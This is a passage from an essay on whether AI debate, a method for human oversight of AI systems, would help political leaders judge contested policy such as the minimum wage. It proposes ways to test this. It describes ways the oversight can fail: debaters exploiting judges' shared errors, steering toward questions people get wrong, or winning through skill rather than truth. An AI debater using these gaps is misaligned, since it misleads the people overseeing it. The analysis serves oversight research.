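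Now suppose a debate picks the right forecast 88% of the time, as often as human judges found the right answer in the story debates of Khan and colleagues. If the leader follows its verdict, the average result is

0.5 × 0.88 × 580,000 − 0.5 × 0.12 × 680,000 ≈ 214,000 pay rises

At the 70% accuracy judges reached on COVID-19 claims, the figure is about 101,000. For the leaders who require 10 or 60, it is zero in both cases, because their decisions would not change.

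Real forecasts could change other leaders' decisions. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) reports a median elasticity of −0.13 across 72 published studies. At that elasticity, raising the million workers' pay by an average of 10% would eliminate 13,000 jobs, and about 76 workers would gain for each job lost, enough to satisfy even the leader who requires 60. So the share of political disagreement that remains once leaders agree on the facts depends on how much the forecasts differ as well as on how much the leaders' requirements do.

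Commentators sometimes accept an opponent's numbers and still reach a different verdict. The Sling, a website about economic policy, accepted an earlier estimate by Clemens and colleagues that fast-food employment had fallen by 2.7%, but argued that the law was a win because the other 97.3% of workers had gained. That is 36 gainers per lost job, too few for the leader who requires 60. The Kent Clark Center, which surveys economists, asks separately whether a $9 minimum would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs and whether the policy would be desirable.

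Debate might help a leader with the second question, though not by finding a correct answer. A leader who requires 60 people to gain for each job lost might accept fewer after learning how quickly laid-off workers find new jobs. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that debaters have to understand a person's values to know which arguments are relevant, and that people often misjudge what they want. Michael saw no existing way to supervise an AI system that helps people work out what they want, because nobody can consult a wiser version of the person, who would know.

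### Questions chosen because they have an answer

The experiments exclude contested questions by design. Like Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Those readers also had to call the question unambiguous, and its writer had to have marked the same answer as correct. A question about whether to raise the minimum wage would fail this test because economists disagree about it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, nearly half of the economists in a 2013 survey agreed that a $9 federal minimum would be desirable.

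*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which studies debates between AI systems, also drops any question with an answer such as "both are" or "none of the", because such answers don't suit a contest between two sides. In policy, they are often the sensible ones.

Experimenters need such rules to score a judge, but the rules affect what a high score means. Everyone who read the story carefully had reached the same conclusion, so a debate that led the judge to it was a quicker way to learn what careful reading would have shown. Experts who have studied the minimum wage carefully still disagree. The experiments don't show what a debate does for a judge when experts are divided, and it may only reproduce the division.

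### The argument for carry-over

Someone who thinks the gains do carry over could argue as follows:

1. Debate makes judges more accurate by exposing claims that an opponent can refute.
2. Policy disputes contain many such claims.
3. Leaders judge arguments in much the same way as the participants did.
4. Judges' errors do not consistently favour one side.

If all of this is true, debate should improve a leader's beliefs about policy, even where nobody can measure the improvement.

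The story experiments cast some doubt on the first premise, because judges may have gained less from refutations than from seeing evidence that one side would have left out. A defender can reply that a leader needs the omitted evidence too. If an adviser cites only Clemens and colleagues on jobs, an opponent would cite Dube. This reply is fair, but while the missing passage in a story often settles the question, the missing paper in the wage dispute gives the leader a second serious estimate and no obvious way to choose between them.

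Policy disputes contain claims that can be refuted, but these may not be the ones that matter. Showing that the job count started ten months early removes a bad argument against California's law, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between Dube and Clemens and colleagues. Refuting bad claims can still be enough for some decisions. If a debate showed that the forecast of 80,000 lost jobs rested on a mistake, the leader who requires 20 gainers would know what to do. The premise holds best when one of the forecasts is plainly wrong, and the leader can't know that in advance.

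A Danish experiment provides direct evidence that politicians handle some information differently from other people. City councillors saw satisfaction figures for two suppliers of care for the elderly and had to say which had performed better. The right answer was a matter of arithmetic (83% against 75%). When the table identified the suppliers as public and private, councillors whose political views fitted the right answer best gave it an estimated 92% of the time, and those whose views fitted it worst gave it 57% of the time. Among councillors told beforehand that they would have to defend their answer to someone who disagreed, the figures were 98% and 44%. Having to justify themselves therefore made the councillors' bias stronger, whereas it seemed to weaken the bias in a sample of ordinary Danes. The increase among politicians came from those who had held office for at least five years.

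A leader who must defend a minimum-wage decision in public is under the same kind of pressure. Strong opinions may be another obstacle. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on unfamiliar technology, people who were less confident before the debate improved by about 4 percentage points more than confident people, although this difference could be due to chance.

Other research suggests that leaders and the public are usually more alike. Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* describes Kertzer's 2022 review of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Some of the other 143 may have involved too few politicians to detect a difference, and none of this research tested how leaders judge a debate. Still, we should not assume that results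 from ordinary participants are irrelevant to politicians. The Danish result also suggests holding the debate before the leader has taken a public position.

The premise about judges' errors is the hardest to defend. Adding more judges doesn't remove an error that they all share. In a wage debate, judges can picture a cleaner with a bigger pay packet or a waiter who has just lost a job more easily than someone whom a restaurant never hired. If most of the job losses are hires that never happen, the debater in favour of the rise has an advantage unrelated to being right. An opponent can point this out, but the judges in the detective cases mostly failed to notice when rhetoric was influencing them.

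*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to make debate tolerate such errors. If people answer at most 1% of some set of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones, the rules could let an honest debater's opponent choose up to 1% of the questions and replace the human answers to them. The honest debater would then win only with an argument that survives any such replacement.

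It is hard to know which set of questions the 1% refers to. Skilled debaters may steer towards unusual questions that people nearly always get wrong, even if people do well on everyday ones. A reader also asked how to measure the error rate for questions without known answers. One reply suggested giving some of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, then comparing their answers with the ordinary ones. This would catch errors caused by haste or ignorance, but not a mistaken belief that the experts share.

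### Debaters with the same slant

Assigning opposite answers to two AI systems doesn't guarantee that they will raise different considerations. Both might treat the minimum wage as a trade-off between pay and jobs and argue only about the size of each effect. Dube also found that workers left their fast-food jobs much less often after California's minimum wage rose. That may matter a great deal to employers and families, but it wouldn't come up if neither debater looked for it.

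If two unrelated debaters each have a 30% chance of overlooking an important point, both would miss it 9% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could both miss it 30% of the time. The transcript would look just as thorough, since each debater would have answered everything the other raised.

Using models from different companies may help less than expected, because the models can share priorities. In their 2025 study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues sorted moral dilemmas into 34 groups by which values conflicted. They found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stable priorities within these groups and shared some of them. For example, the models consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. The study didn't cover economic policy, so we don't know whether the same is true of jobs and wages. To look for a shared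 slant, a leader's staff could ask employers, unions and economists of different schools to list the main considerations before the debate, then check which ones the debaters never raised.

### Who frames the question

The wording of the question also limits what the leader will hear, as it did in the Team B exercise. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses bills for the US Congress, forecast the effects of three possible federal minimums. Its figures, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) reported them, imply very different numbers of gainers per lost job:

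| Minimum wage by 2025 | Workers with higher pay | Jobs lost | Gainers per lost job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 17 million | 1.3 million | 13 |
| $12 | 5 million | 0.3 million | 17 |
| $10 | 1.5 million | little effect | very high |

A leader who requires 15 gainers should reject $15 and accept $12. If staff ask the debaters only whether to adopt $15, the leader may correctly reject it and never learn that $12 was a better option. This can happen even if both debaters argue honestly and the judge makes no mistakes.

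The definition of a gainer has a similar effect. The CBO thought another 10 million people earning slightly more than $15 might also get a rise. If they all did, there would be 21 gainers per lost job instead of 13, and a leader who requires 20 would change sides without learning anything new about employment.

The best option might be a larger tax credit for low earners rather than a minimum wage. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *What Do Economists Think about the Minimum Wage?* cites a survey of economists in which 64% called such a credit a "very" efficient way to address the needs of people on low incomes, and 64% called a $15 minimum "not at all" efficient. The institute campaigns against regulation and had reason to like this result. A debate over raising the minimum might still leave out the tax credit, because the debater against the increase could win without mentioning it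 and the debater for the increase has good reason not to bring it up. Adding a third debater to propose alternatives would be a simple remedy.

### Forecasts with a fragile link

A forecast of job losses depends on several estimates, such as how many people earn less than the new minimum, how much their pay will rise and how employers will respond. Changing one estimate can reverse the decision. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds*, the CBO forecast 1.3 million lost jobs by assuming that employers would respond more strongly than it had assumed in 2014. With the 2014 assumption, the forecast would have been about 700,000. Since 17 million people would gain, the ratio would rise from 13 gainers per lost job to 24, and the leader who requires 20 would support the policy instead of opposing it.

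In this case a think tank that favours higher minimum wages found the assumption and worked out its effect. In a good debate, an opponent would do the same for the leader, who could then ask for evidence about how employers respond. But a forecast from a large economic model may rest on hundreds of assumptions, many of them slightly doubtful. If the opponent can say only that some of them are probably wrong, the leader faces the same difficulty as the judges of obfuscated arguments in the physics debates.

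Several separate estimates are safer than one long chain if they don't all depend on the same assumption. The CBO gave a likely range of about zero to 3.7 million lost jobs around its central figure. A debate over whether the number is 700,000 or 1.3 million could leave the leader much too sure that one of them is right.

### Four feasible tests

Researchers could test parts of the argument for carry-over without knowing the best policy.

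The most direct test uses forecasts that can be checked later. Before a state raises its minimum wage, judges estimate the chance that official figures will show fewer restaurant jobs a year later. Some then read a debate, others hear one adviser argue for its own forecast, and a third group gets neither. All of them estimate again, and the researchers score the estimates when the figures come out. The test could also show whether more confident judges are more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that people who were at least 85% sure after a debate about technology were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, but only 28% were that sure.

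The main obstacle is the number of independent judgments required. Researchers need roughly 350 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Fifty people judging the same forecast don't provide fifty independent judgments, because an unexpected recession would make many of them wrong at once. The test would therefore need many different policies. It also wouldn't show how many jobs the wage rise eliminated, because a correct forecast of total employment doesn't show what employment would have been without the rise.

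Researchers wouldn't have to wait if they used past evaluations and hid the results from the judges. For example, they could describe a job-training scheme that a government tested in a randomised trial, give the debaters only what people knew beforehand, and ask the judge to predict what the trial found. The trial would also provide evidence of what would have happened without the scheme, because it includes people who missed out by chance. However, the published result may be in the AI debaters' training data, so researchers would need trials that finished after the models were trained. Some policies, such as the minimum wage, are rarely randomised, and choosing only policies with clear results would bring back the selection problem of the story experiments. Researchers would learn little about decisions for which no good evaluation is possible.

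Testing debate with planted errors would take less work. Researchers could write an accurate brief for each side, then add a mistake to one of them at random, such as a job count that starts before the law does. They would record whether the opponent exposes the mistake and whether the judge stops relying on it. Unlike in the detective experiment, the opponent would have a chance to reply. Researchers could also remove an important study from both briefs to see whether either debater notices. This method needs an answer key only for the planted mistakes, so it works on policies about which experts disagree. But it can't test whether debate exposes mistakes that the researchers don't recognise themselves, and planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. A judge could also catch every false statistic and still trust a weak forecast too much.

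Finally, researchers could repeat the debate with the sides and judges changed. Suppose systems A and B debate the wage rise 20 times, each defending it in ten debates, with a new group of judges each time. If the rise wins 15 times regardless of which system defends it, the verdict probably reflects the arguments or the judges' opinions. If A wins 15 times whichever side it takes, the verdict depends mostly on the debater's skill. If the results look random, a leader who had heard only one debate would have been relying on something close to a coin toss. This test needs no answer key, and researchers could run it before a real decision. It can't detect a mistake that all the judges share or a consideration that both systems leave out, because those would produce the same verdict every time.

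In all of these tests, judges could state separately how many jobs they expect the policy to eliminate and how many people they think must gain to justify each lost job. Researchers could then see whether a debate had changed a judge's values or the judge's forecast, though only the forecast could be checked against a correct answer.
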